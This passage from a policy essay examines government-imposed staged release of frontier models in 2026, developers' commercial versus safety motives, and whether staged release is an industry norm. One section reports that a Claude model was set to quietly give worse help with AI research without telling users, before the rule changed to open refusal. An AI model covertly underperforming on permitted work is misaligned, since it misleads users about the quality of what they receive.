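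OpenAI's post also attributes the restriction to a government request in one passage, but in another it presents the phased release as the company's own response to uncertainty about the model. Altman wrote on social media that the company was doing this "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". So OpenAI probably would not have restricted the model this much on its own, even if it agreed that caution was sensible.

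In the same post, OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems. It accepted the limits for now because it thought they were the quickest route to a wider release. Its objection is partly commercial, since it could not sell GPT-5.6 to most of its customers in the meantime. But the point about defenders has some force on its own, because the 20 companies with access were far fewer than the 200 or so organisations that Anthropic had admitted to its Mythos programme by then.

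The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began. This was a staged release by the strict definition, because OpenAI planned from the start to admit everyone and used the preview to study whether its filters stopped misuse and whether they hindered legitimate work. The sequence of access also closely matched the June order, with about a month for the government and then access for selected partners, although officials had not yet written the framework.

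### The argument that this is licensing

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though none creates one on its own. The government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner thinks OpenAI's agreement was voluntary only in name, because the company must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic.

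The Foundation for American Innovation, which advised against such powers, reached a similar view. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as setting up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the GPT-5.6 request as answering whether the government had singled Anthropic out.

The case is strongest for Anthropic, which for 18 days legally needed a licence before a foreigner could use either model. OpenAI's case is less clear. It had been working with officials before the directive of 12 June, and Fortune (2026) reports that it described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI had seen the government shut down a competitor's product, so it could feel pressure without an explicit threat. GPT-5.6 is therefore good evidence of pressure, but weaker evidence of a system that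 applies to every advanced model.

Outsiders cannot check whether the Trump administration's AI framework requires staged release. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework by the August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

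In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders could not find out which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether developers could still share a model with foreign governments. The last point matters for staged release because the UK's AI Security Institute has been one of the few outside bodies to test such models before most people could use them.

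### What changes when the state sets the stages

In 2019 OpenAI could only ask other developers to wait, whereas a government can require every developer in its territory to do so. An American company could then hold back without worrying about losing customers to a less careful American rival. The government may also know things about foreign hackers that a developer does not. These advantages are why Anthropic and many supporters of safety rules want a law.

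Officials also have more reason than developers to end a stage too late, because they lose nothing from a delay but may be blamed for an attack. A developer may end a stage too early, since it loses money every day that most customers have to wait. GPT-5.6 got through in 12 days, which suggests that official delay has not been a serious problem so far. However, the order sets no deadline for extending access from trusted partners to the public.

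The choice of partners may change too. Anthropic had admitted partners from more than 15 countries, but when the government let Mythos 5 return, the first group included only US organisations. Nationality is a natural criterion for an export control, but it is a poor way to choose who repairs software, because a flaw in a widely used program affects people everywhere.

A government can also favour its allies. Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic one. There is no evidence that this has happened, but secret rules would make it hard to detect. Smaller developers have a more immediate complaint about unequal access to the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies had read it,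 while open-source developers had largely not been shown it.

The NSA has its own conflict of interest, because it decides which models are dangerous enough for review and also spies on foreign computer networks, work for which a model skilled at hacking is useful. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to use their early access to probe models for offensive as well as defensive uses. Thirty days of exclusive access to such a model would give an intelligence agency a head start. A civilian testing body would have less reason to want one, but the main US candidate, the Commerce Department's AI centre, has lost some of its political independence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials now report informally to a White House office.

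Companies and their customers need some way to challenge a decision to restrict a model. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with public disclosure and court review. This seems better than either arrangement tried so far. With GPT-2, OpenAI published its reasons but answered to nobody, while in June 2026 elected officials were in charge but published very little of their reasoning.

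All of this works mainly for hosted models. The government could have Fable 5 switched off, and switched on again 19 days later, because Anthropic ran the model on its own servers. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the directive would have been practically useless by 12 June. A government would have to act before publication to stage an open-weight release, which is legally difficult in the United States. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. Courts may also treat weights as a form of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unsettled but thinks any licensing system for weights should include free speech protections anyway.

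American rules also don't control when a company in Beijing publishes its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 less than three weeks after the American government cleared GPT-5.6, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 a month later. Both were weaker at hacking than the best American models, so the American restrictions still delayed access to the strongest hacking capabilities. But a long American delay would become less useful each month as other developers caught up, as they did while OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019.

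## Was safety the real reason for holding models back?

Since 2019, critics have accused AI developers of talking about safety while pursuing publicity or profit. They are partly right. OpenAI's chief scientist said in 2023 that competition was a bigger reason than safety for keeping GPT-4's design secret, and OpenAI had good commercial reasons to keep GPT-3's weights private. But self-interest does much less to explain the later stages of GPT-2's release or why Anthropic still stops most customers from using its best model for hacking.

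### The argument in steps

Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues argued in *The Openness of AI* (2023) that companies had cited problems such as misinformation and bias as reasons for closing off their technology, when they often just wanted an advantage over competitors. Serazio pointed out in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning about AI's dangers also advertises its power.

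The full argument goes like this:

1. Restricting a model also brings the developer publicity, protects its trade secrets, lets it charge fees and saves scarce computing power.
2. These benefits are large enough that the developer would have restricted the model even if it had thought the model harmless.
3. A reason that made no difference to a decision does little to explain it, so safety does little to explain why developers hold models back.

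The first step is true of most restrictions to some degree, although few bring all four benefits. OpenAI, for example, earned no fees from GPT-2. Most of the dispute is about the second step, because it concerns what a developer would have done in other circumstances. The third step is weaker than it looks, because restricting a model involves several decisions. A company might keep a model on its own servers to make money and still decide who may use it, and for what, on safety grounds.

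### Publicity

OpenAI let a few journalists use the full GPT-2 before announcing it in February 2019, while researchers got only the smallest version. The EFF, a digital rights organisation, complained that this had produced headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" and left outside experts unable to judge how good the model was. OpenAI had published only a list of possible misuses, without a proper assessment of the risks. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the widely used AI programming library Keras, was among those who called the episode a publicity stunt.

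OpenAI had a use for the attention. In March 2019 it announced a new corporate structure that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. Harrison and colleagues quote Britt Paris, a disinformation researcher at Rutgers University, who thought OpenAI seemed to be trying to "capitalize off of panic around AI".

Two OpenAI researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, said they were not confident that people would use the model for more good than harm. That is a reason to withhold the weights, but it does not explain why OpenAI invited journalists before researchers. If OpenAI wanted a public debate, it needed press coverage, but it also needed people who could check its claims, and it could have invited some of them at the same time as the journalists.

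Still, a developer that wants publicity has little reason to restrict access to its models. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days in 2022 because anybody could try it, and it made OpenAI far more famous than GPT-2 had. OpenAI deliberately avoided attention with GPT-3.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of the same thing, calling its restriction of Claude Mythos Preview "clearly incredible marketing". He compared the company to someone who has built a bomb and offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). But $100 million was the value of the free use that Anthropic had offered its partners, so it wasn't charging them at first. Altman also promised that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases, although it was restricting GPT-5.4-Cyber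 at around the same time.

Observers with less at stake had similar suspicions. In *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the education company DeepLearning.AI conceded that Anthropic's caution might be justified but saw "elements of a publicity stunt" in it, as in OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Marcus noted that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the announcement. This is weak evidence, because investors had another reason to value the company more highly. Its revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of the year, before it announced Mythos, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

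In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) defends the companies against the broader charge that they talk about danger to sell their products. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He also shows that Amodei was debating the dangers of superhuman AI in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. While working at OpenAI, Amodei constantly insisted that its work was too dangerous to release.

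This is good evidence that Amodei means what he says. But a sincere fear of extinction does not explain why a company withheld a particular model, especially one it feared for other reasons. Alexander's account also suggests that a large organisation may not have a single real reason. According to a policy adviser at OpenAI who proposed that AI labs cooperate to avoid an arms race, the company's president, Greg Brockman, responded by repeatedly asking how it could raise more money and win. Colleagues who disagreed this much could still support the same restriction for different reasons.

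### Trade secrets

The strongest evidence that safety was not the real reason comes from OpenAI itself. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, design or training data, or how much computing it had used. Its technical report gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Vincent asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, to explain the decision in an interview for The Verge, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. Sutskever replied that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build and that many others wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", although he expected this to change as models became able to do more harm.

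Sutskever also said that training data "is technology", and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters. Some outsiders suspected that the company also wanted to avoid copyright lawsuits. Sutskever did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

These remarks only partly support the charge. Sutskever was explaining why OpenAI kept secret how it built GPT-4, whereas staged release is about who may use a model and when. OpenAI was also hardly using safety as a cover if it named competition first in its report and its chief scientist then confirmed that order.

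OpenAI also discussed safety as a reason for secrecy long before it had anything to sell. In emails that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed before the lab's launch in December 2015 that its board should have to approve any release of technology that might endanger humanity. In 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science" (Fortune, 2024). In its public charter of April 2018, the lab predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published.

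OpenAI released the emails to defend itself against a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk, so it presumably picked ones that helped its case. Their dates are still useful, because OpenAI's leaders did not conclude until 2017 that they could not raise enough money as a non-profit. Asked in 2023 why OpenAI had stopped sharing its research, Sutskever also said "Flat out, we were wrong", as if it had changed its mind, but the emails show that in 2016 he already expected it to stop.

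### When a company gains by publishing

Publishing a model is sometimes in a developer's own interest, so the second step of the argument, that self-interest favours restriction, does not always hold. On 1 October 2022 Altman wrote to OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had published the weights of its image generator less than two months earlier. Altman thought the release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, and Willison (2026) reproduces the passage.

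The email supports the suspicion that OpenAI judged releases by their effect on competitors. The passage does not mention misuse, although OpenAI had given misuse as one reason for withholding GPT-3's weights in 2020. That danger was smaller by October 2022, because anyone could already download BLOOM, a model of about GPT-3's size. But the email also shows that a company can pursue profit by giving a model away. A company that sells access to a better model loses little by publishing an older or weaker one, while a start-up that hoped to sell something similar may lose its whole business.

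OpenAI apparently did not carry out Altman's plan at the time, since it published no open-weight language model until gpt-oss in 2025. Developers have had other selfish reasons to be open. NVIDIA could sell more processors by publishing training code, and OpenAI considered openness an advantage in hiring when it started. So restricting a model is no more a sign of a hidden motive than publishing one.

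### Fees, computing power and competitors

The wish to charge for access is a more convincing explanation for why companies keep weights private in the long run. EleutherAI and BigScience did not sell access to their models and published the weights, while OpenAI, AI21 and Cohere sold access and kept their largest models on their own servers, as we would expect if revenue were the motive. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also had some of the most capable models, and so had more reason to worry about misuse.

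A newer explanation is a shortage of computing power. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* lists this as one of three theories for why Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026. On this theory, the model was too expensive to run for everyone until the company had signed large new deals for computing. This is plausible, since Amodei told Chang that Anthropic had planned for its computing to grow tenfold in a year, while revenue in early 2026 was growing at an annual rate of eightyfold. Chang also mentioned reports of strained servers and users running out of their allowance.

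Anthropic's June release included a restriction that protected its competitive position much more directly. The company made Claude Fable 5 worse at helping people develop advanced language models, and did not plan to tell users when this happened. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* quotes the company's explanation that such help might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called the secrecy "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*. Anthropic soon changed the rule so that the model would refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and users would know.

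Anthropic's safety reason is coherent, but if the danger is that AI develops too fast, Anthropic's own research also adds to that danger, and the limit applied only to customers. To justify this, Anthropic would have to believe it is much more careful than its competitors. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks it does believe this, and that people find its safety policies persuasive because its staff don't see them as excuses. He also finds it remarkable how often these policies benefit its business. For example, the 30-day usage records that Anthropic keeps for safety would also be very useful for training new models, although Anthropic has said it won't use them that way.

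### Restrictions that cost something

If a developer would have restricted a model anyway, for its own benefit, the restriction should not leave it worse off. Amodei told Chang that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially, and that cutting off customers in China had cost it several hundred million dollars, then a large part of its revenue. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but for nine weeks Anthropic did keep most customers from buying access to its most capable model, and some of them could buy from OpenAI or Google instead. OpenAI's two-week pause in training in August 2026 also delayed its work, and gave it no restricted product to advertise.

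However, such a loss can be an investment. Thompson argues that Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it recruit talented researchers, many of them from OpenAI. A company may also give up sales now to gain the trust of customers and governments later. An expensive restriction is therefore evidence that a company isn't seeking quick profit, but much weaker evidence that it has no long-term commercial motive.

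The Grover team and Connor Leahy held back their models in 2019 even though they had no customers or investors to please, so not every restriction was commercial. But neither acted mainly out of fear that their model was dangerous, so their decisions are weak evidence that developers held models back for safety.

A better sign of a genuine safety motive is that a developer looks for evidence that could justify releasing a model it has held back, and acts on that evidence. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 after reporting little misuse, and it published gpt-oss after trying to make the model dangerous and failing to reach its own threshold. A company that wanted an excuse to keep these models would have had no reason to look for such evidence.

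### How to tell the motives apart

The motives lead to different predictions about what a developer does.

| Motive | Which models it holds back | Who gets early access | What ends the restriction | What it publishes about risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Those that do worst in tests for danger | People who can study or reduce the harm | Test results, new safeguards or similar models elsewhere | Findings that others can check, including reassuring ones |
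| Publicity | The most impressive | Journalists and famous partners | Fading public interest | Mostly frightening examples |
| Trade secrets | Those ahead of competitors' models | Few people, under contract | Competitors catching up | Results without methods |
| Fees | Those people will pay for | Large customers | The model losing its commercial value | Whatever reassures customers |
| Scarce computing | The most expensive to run | Customers who pay most | New hardware | Nothing in particular |

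Some evidence fits both safety and commercial motives. A developer may publish a model when competitors catch up because it no longer has a secret to protect, or because withholding the model no longer prevents misuse. The most useful evidence comes from cases where a developer concerned about safety would act differently from one protecting a commercial advantage.

Trade secrets and fees explain almost nothing about GPT-2's staged release, because OpenAI published a paper at the start, eventually released all the weights, and never charged for the model. The charge that OpenAI wanted publicity is fair for the February announcement, when it gave journalists early access and published only a bare list of risks. The charge is fairly weak for the rest of the release. A lab that mainly wanted headlines could have stopped in February, but OpenAI went on to negotiate slow legal agreements with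 four research partners and publish findings that complicated its own case, such as how unreliable detectors were.

OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights, even after outsiders could download models of similar size. It also withheld versions of GPT-3 that were no bigger than the GPT-2 models already on the internet. Fear of misuse cannot explain this, but a wish to charge for access can. That wish does not explain why OpenAI vetted applications and banned some uses altogether. So the company probably withheld the weights mostly for commercial reasons and made many of its rules for using the model out of concern about misuse.

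Anthropic restricted Mythos after tests of a specific danger and gave it first to organisations that could repair software. It also published a detailed system card, briefed the government and helped companies fix the flaws, steps that the Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised as public-spirited. The choice of partners is weaker evidence that safety was the motive. Amazon and Google make software that much of the world depends on, but they also supply Anthropic with computing power, so it had commercial reasons to please them. The Linux Foundation's inclusion is easier to explain by safety alone.

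The timing of the June release is consistent with Anthropic having waited for new filters, new hardware or both. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so they presumably need about the same computing power to run. Anthropic still gives only vetted users the version with fewer limits on hacking. A shortage of computing power would give it no reason to treat hacking requests differently. Safety explains this difference much better, even if hardware affected when ordinary customers could start using the model.

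### Why a mixed motive does not settle the matter

Whether a developer was right to restrict a model depends on how much harm the restriction prevented, what people lost by having to wait, and whether a milder measure would have worked. This is true even if the developer also made money.

Critics can have good objections to a restriction even when the developer's only motive is safety. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic objected to OpenAI keeping GPT-4's training data secret, telling Vincent that people need to know what the model learned from before they can judge where it will fail. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at NVIDIA, thought that withholding GPT-2 hurt students and researchers with few resources while doing little to stop determined abusers.

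A developer's motives matter when outsiders have to take its word for the danger, as they did with most of the exploits that Mythos wrote. If the developer stood to gain, outsiders have good reason to ask for an independent test and to look for mistakes that self-interest would encourage, such as choosing large customers as partners or keeping a restriction after the danger has passed.

Sincere developers need outside checks too. Thompson fears Anthropic partly because he thinks its staff are sincere, since people who are sure of their good intentions can justify almost anything to themselves. Jess Whittlestone, who led AI policy at a British think tank, told Vincent in 2023 that OpenAI had good reasons for revealing so little about GPT-4. She still thought individual companies should not make such decisions, and wanted independent bodies to examine the risks.

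## Did staged release become an industry norm?

Staged release has not become an industry-wide norm. Many developers now restrict their models, but most do so for reasons that do not depend on what other developers do, and those who publish everything at once face few consequences. A few groups followed something like a norm for several months in 2019, and another norm may be forming among the companies whose models are best at hacking.

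### What makes a practice a norm

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm because they expect enough others to follow it and believe that others think they should. If they lose these expectations, they do what suits them. Some also need to fear a penalty, which may be as mild as gossip. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is common but is not a norm in her sense, because people would continue even if everyone else stopped.

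Bicchieri defines a custom as "independently motivated actions that happen to be similar" (quoted in a review of her later book, *Norms in the Wild*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). An AI company that keeps its weights private to charge for access is following a custom, even if all its competitors do the same. A practice can be a custom for some people and a norm for others. Some people wash their hands to protect themselves, while others do it as part of a shared effort against disease and would stop if nobody else joined in.

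Norms are most useful where everyone gains from cooperation but each party is tempted to cheat. Suppose two labs have built similar models. If both wait before publishing, each gets a benefit of 3, because the public has time to prepare. If only one publishes immediately, it gets 4 because of the attention, and the other gets 0. If both publish immediately, each gets 1. Each lab does better by publishing immediately, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both waited.

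Now suppose that other researchers disapprove of a lab that publishes alone, and that this reduces the value of publishing alone by 2, to 2. A lab that expects the other to wait will then wait too. But a lab that expects the other to publish will still publish, because 1 is better than 0 and nobody disapproves when both labs publish. The norm therefore holds only as long as each lab expects the other to follow it.

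If staged release is a norm, many developers should practice it and expect it of each other, and those who don't practice it should face criticism or lose goodwill. Government penalties don't count, because Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from legal rules. The American government's intervention in two releases in June 2026 is therefore not evidence of a norm.

### How common is it?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has the latest yearly figures, based on Epoch AI's list of notable models. Developers offered 45 of the 95 models on the list for 2025 through an API, the most common method of release. The second most common was publishing the weights without restrictions on their use. API-only releases have increased steadily since 2020. Developers have also become more secretive about how they train models. They withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models and made it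 open source for only four, whereas in 2020 the two groups were about the same size.

Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, for example because other researchers often cite them or because they improved on the best earlier results. The list therefore leaves some models out, and changes from year to year partly reflect which models seemed notable.

Restricted access is clearly common, but these figures provide very little evidence about staging. Epoch AI gives each model a single label, such as "API access" for GPT-5.5 or "Open weights (unrestricted)" for Kimi K2.6. A model that reached the public in four steps over nine months gets the same label as one released all at once. The label "unreleased" covers models that only the developer or selected partners can use, so it applies both to a preview that a company plans to widen next month and to a model it never plans to release.

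Counting staged releases requires going through announcements one by one. Among the clearest cases since 2019 are GPT-2, GPT-3, DALL-E 2 and GPT-5.6 from OpenAI, the Mythos models from Anthropic, and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. Four of these six come from OpenAI, and former OpenAI employees lead Anthropic. The list is surely incomplete, because companies do not announce every trial with a few customers. But OpenAI alone had 19 models on Epoch AI's list for 2025, so openly staged releases seem to be the exception even there.

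The count also depends on how loosely one uses the term. In *Staged release* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who reviews the safety practices of AI labs, complained that it had become vaguer since GPT-2. For a model that people use only through an API, he thought it could mean any of the following:

- releasing a weaker version first
- admitting only a small number of users at first
- switching off some functions at first, such as fine-tuning

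Many hosted models meet this standard, since companies often add functions after a launch. GPT-3's customers, for instance, had to wait about 18 months before they could fine-tune it. But if almost any launch meets the standard, it is hard to criticise a developer for failing to meet it.

### What researchers thought in 2019

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) reported a survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences. They emailed 3,030 people in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. The timing suited this topic because outsiders had just published their own large models and OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2.

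Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", which they defined as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing any work that might do harm. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to change the publication decision, for example by withholding part of the work. Of the respondents, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed, even though the question included a reminder that such reviews take up researchers' time.

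This is considerable support for thinking before publishing, but not for staged release, because a review panel could still decide to release everything at once.

Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Each respondent was asked about three of seven parts and chose from six answers, ranging from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". Of those asked about a general description of the methods, 84% said it must be shared every time, compared with only 22% of those asked about the trained model. On average, respondents thought that researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share code, data and models. Answers from universities and companies did not differ significantly.

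If the survey is a fair guide, withholding a model's weights broke a much weaker rule than some of OpenAI's critics implied when they accused it of betraying the principles of science. OpenAI had also kept its colleagues' trust. Respondents rated how far they trusted various organisations to develop AI in the public interest, from 0 to 3, and OpenAI averaged 1.50, slightly ahead of Microsoft at 1.43 and far ahead of Facebook at 0.58.

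However, respondents gave only their own opinions, so the survey lacks important information about what they thought other researchers would do or expect of them. These opinions and expectations can differ a lot. In the early 1970s, landlords interviewed in Oregon all said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but guessed that only half of other landlords would. Similarly, a researcher could approve of caution but still publish because they assume everyone else will.

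The people who answered also have less influence over releases now. About 80% of them worked at universities, compared with 68% of those who did not answer. Universities on their own produced one of Epoch AI's 95 notable models for 2025, while companies produced 87.

A much smaller survey came closer to measuring a norm. The 20 researchers who answered questions after the Partnership on AI's dinner in 2019 wanted any restrictions to apply to every organisation. They were apparently more willing to hold back if others did the same, which is how Bicchieri expects people to think about a norm. But 20 dinner guests interested in the topic cannot represent the whole field.

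### What developers expect of each other

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) published the conclusions of a meeting of experts from leading labs, universities and civil society, including Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2. The experts wrote that the opposing camps were starting to agree that open release was "a positive and enduring feature of the AI ecosystem", while recognising its risks and limits. This view does not imply that every developer should withhold its weights. It is compatible with publishing them in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but the quoted conclusion does not require that.

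Stein-Perlman's post is better evidence about staging. He noted that people regularly mention staged release as a good thing for leading labs to do, but the only analysis of it he had seen was Shevlane's thesis. When he tried to write down what labs should do, he admitted that he had just made it up and asked readers for something better. People cannot expect a company to follow a rule until they know roughly what the rule is, and in 2024 even Stein-Perlman, who spent his time checking what labs did, could not find one for staged release.

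The leading companies have criticised each other for restricting models at least as openly as for releasing them. Sam Altman called Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview marketing, and OpenAI wrote of its own preview of GPT-5.6 that such a process should not become the default. If these companies thought that a developer in Anthropic's position ought to start with selected users, Altman's remark would be an odd thing to say. (He was also talking about a competitor.)

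Developers' behaviour in 2026 suggests more agreement than their statements do. Within seven months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave security specialists early access to models with strong hacking skills. This could be the start of a norm, but it could just as well be a custom that none of them feels obliged to follow, because all three had similar models, faced similar dangers and wanted the same kind of customers. OpenAI's restricted model came soon after Anthropic's, which suggests that OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic, but it could have done so without feeling any obligation.

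Moonshot's rule of keeping Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable at hacking than established closed models is a borderline case. The company based its decision on what other developers had already done, as it would under a norm, but nothing in its account suggests that it feared their disapproval.

### What breaking ranks has cost

The two Brown students who published a copy of GPT-2 in August 2019 do not seem to have suffered for it. Their university later celebrated their work, and one of them, Aaron Gokaslan, went on to contribute to BLOOM. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and was still included in the White House's safety commitments three days later.

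In 2019, people did expect disapproval for releasing models. The Grover team held back its largest model partly to avoid annoying colleagues, and the Google team that lent computers to the Brown students asked them to publish quietly. In Bicchieri's theory, a norm depends on the disapproval people expect, so these expectations matter even if few people would really have objected. People may learn that they were wrong when somebody publishes and nothing much happens. The Brown release gave anyone who was still waiting only out of fear less reason to wait.

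Holding back GPT-2 also drew criticism, with critics accusing OpenAI of a publicity stunt. If developers are criticized whether they release a model or hold it back, criticism gives them little reason to prefer either choice.

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and fire at targets by themselves. About 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Saying so in a survey is much easier than resigning, but these figures would still give an employer reason to worry. The survey had no similar question about a lab that publishes a dangerous model.

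Critics outside the companies sometimes complain when a developer seems to abandon staged release. In March 2025, OpenAI published a post about its approach to safety that did not mention staged deployment, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. One expert told the magazine that OpenAI had not shown its new standards to be better than the old ones, and another described its approach as "reckless experimenting". Informal penalties like this support a norm, but this one was mild and came from people who had no models of their own to release.

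### The case that GPT-2 set a precedent

Two sources support the view that GPT-2 changed the industry. Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI* states that various universities and companies later adopted the same release strategy. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits OpenAI's release decision with starting the most attention-grabbing AI governance debate of 2019.

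The next year, NeurIPS required authors to describe the possible effects of their work on society, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after consulting ethics advisers. Both measures apply to far more research than staged release does. But a conference can reject a paper, so authors had to comply whether or not they expected others to. It is also unclear how much GPT-2 influenced these measures, since researchers had other concerns too, such as facial recognition.

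Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, examined GPT-2's release in a 2020 case study. VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice* reports that she credited OpenAI with encouraging developers to think about the ethics of a release. She also observed that it was not yet the norm for developers to state a system's effects on society, let alone to delay a release because of them.

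Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, describes how Newman weighed the benefits and drawbacks of staged release, which gives policymakers time to prepare but delays good uses and makes it harder for independent researchers to evaluate a model. After one release, a doctor at Imperial College London adapted GPT-2 to writing scientific abstracts in 24 hours, which could have happened months earlier. According to Wright, Newman contrasted staged release with the field's norm of publishing everything at once, so a fairly sympathetic observer still saw it as the exception more than a year after the GPT-2 announcement.

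The precedent is therefore real, but it is mostly a precedent for discussing harm before publication. Far fewer developers copied the steps.

### The case that commerce replaced it

Another view is that staged release was a brief transition between two business models. *The Rise of Open Weights*, a history by the software consultancy Scott Logic, describes how OpenAI published everything about its first GPT model, released the second in stages and kept the third closed. Training costs rose from tens of thousands of dollars for GPT-2 to an estimated several million for GPT-3. A lab that spends millions on training needs income, and it cannot easily charge for a model that anyone can download.

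The commercial argument explains well why so many companies keep model weights on their own servers. It fits the AI Index figures, in which API-only releases rise from 2020, the year OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3. But OpenAI still staged that release by admitting customers gradually. The argument better explains the companies that copied the hosted service without OpenAI's careful vetting.

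### The case that it holds among the leaders

A norm can exist without covering everybody, because people care most about the opinions of a particular circle, which Bicchieri calls their reference network. OpenAI, for example, may care what Anthropic and Google do and take little notice of a start-up that publishes its weights. The circle is small, since OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

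Such a norm could work even if open-weight developers ignored it, because their models are usually some months behind the best closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimated an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in an earlier analysis. Anthropic released a public model of the same class nine weeks after Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's and Google's recent previews each lasted less than two weeks. If the leading closed developers all hold back for a few weeks, open models will usually not catch up in that time. The estimate covers general ability, though, and an open model could catch up sooner in one dangerous skill.

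The case for a norm is weak because there is a lack of evidence that these companies feel bound by each other's expectations. Open-weight developers are also hard to classify, because Z.ai did stage GLM-5.3. One reader replied to Stein-Perlman's post that people should demand staged release most firmly of companies that publish weights. That makes sense, because nobody can withdraw published weights, but companies that compete by being open have the most to gain from ignoring the demand.

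### The case that it never was a norm

The evidence from 2020 to 2025 best supports the sceptical view that staged release did not become an industry norm. Developers had no precise rule to follow, they mostly acted for their own reasons, and those who released their models in full immediately faced no serious penalty.

Stein-Perlman added that this might not matter, because most new models are only slightly better than the last and the public already gets used to them gradually. A lab that tests its models thoroughly, leaves a margin for error and watches for misuse may not also need staged release. But he thought that no lab did all of these things very well, and he expected staging to become more important once a small improvement could allow catastrophic misuse. If he had to ask for something, he would ask labs to release their strongest models at first without fine-tuning or powerful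 scaffolding, the software that lets a model carry out long tasks. Labs could give more access to users they trust or can watch closely.

Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos, two years later, is similar to that last suggestion. Anthropic's tests had found a large jump in a dangerous skill, the situation in which he thought staging would be worthwhile. So the sceptics' view may hold for past releases but not for future ones.

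They are less convincing about the summer of 2019, when Hugging Face, AI21 and the Grover team all made their restraint depend on what others did or thought. This was a small norm, or at least the beginning of one. It ended once some groups had published, much as the example of the two labs would predict.

### What GPT-2's authors think now

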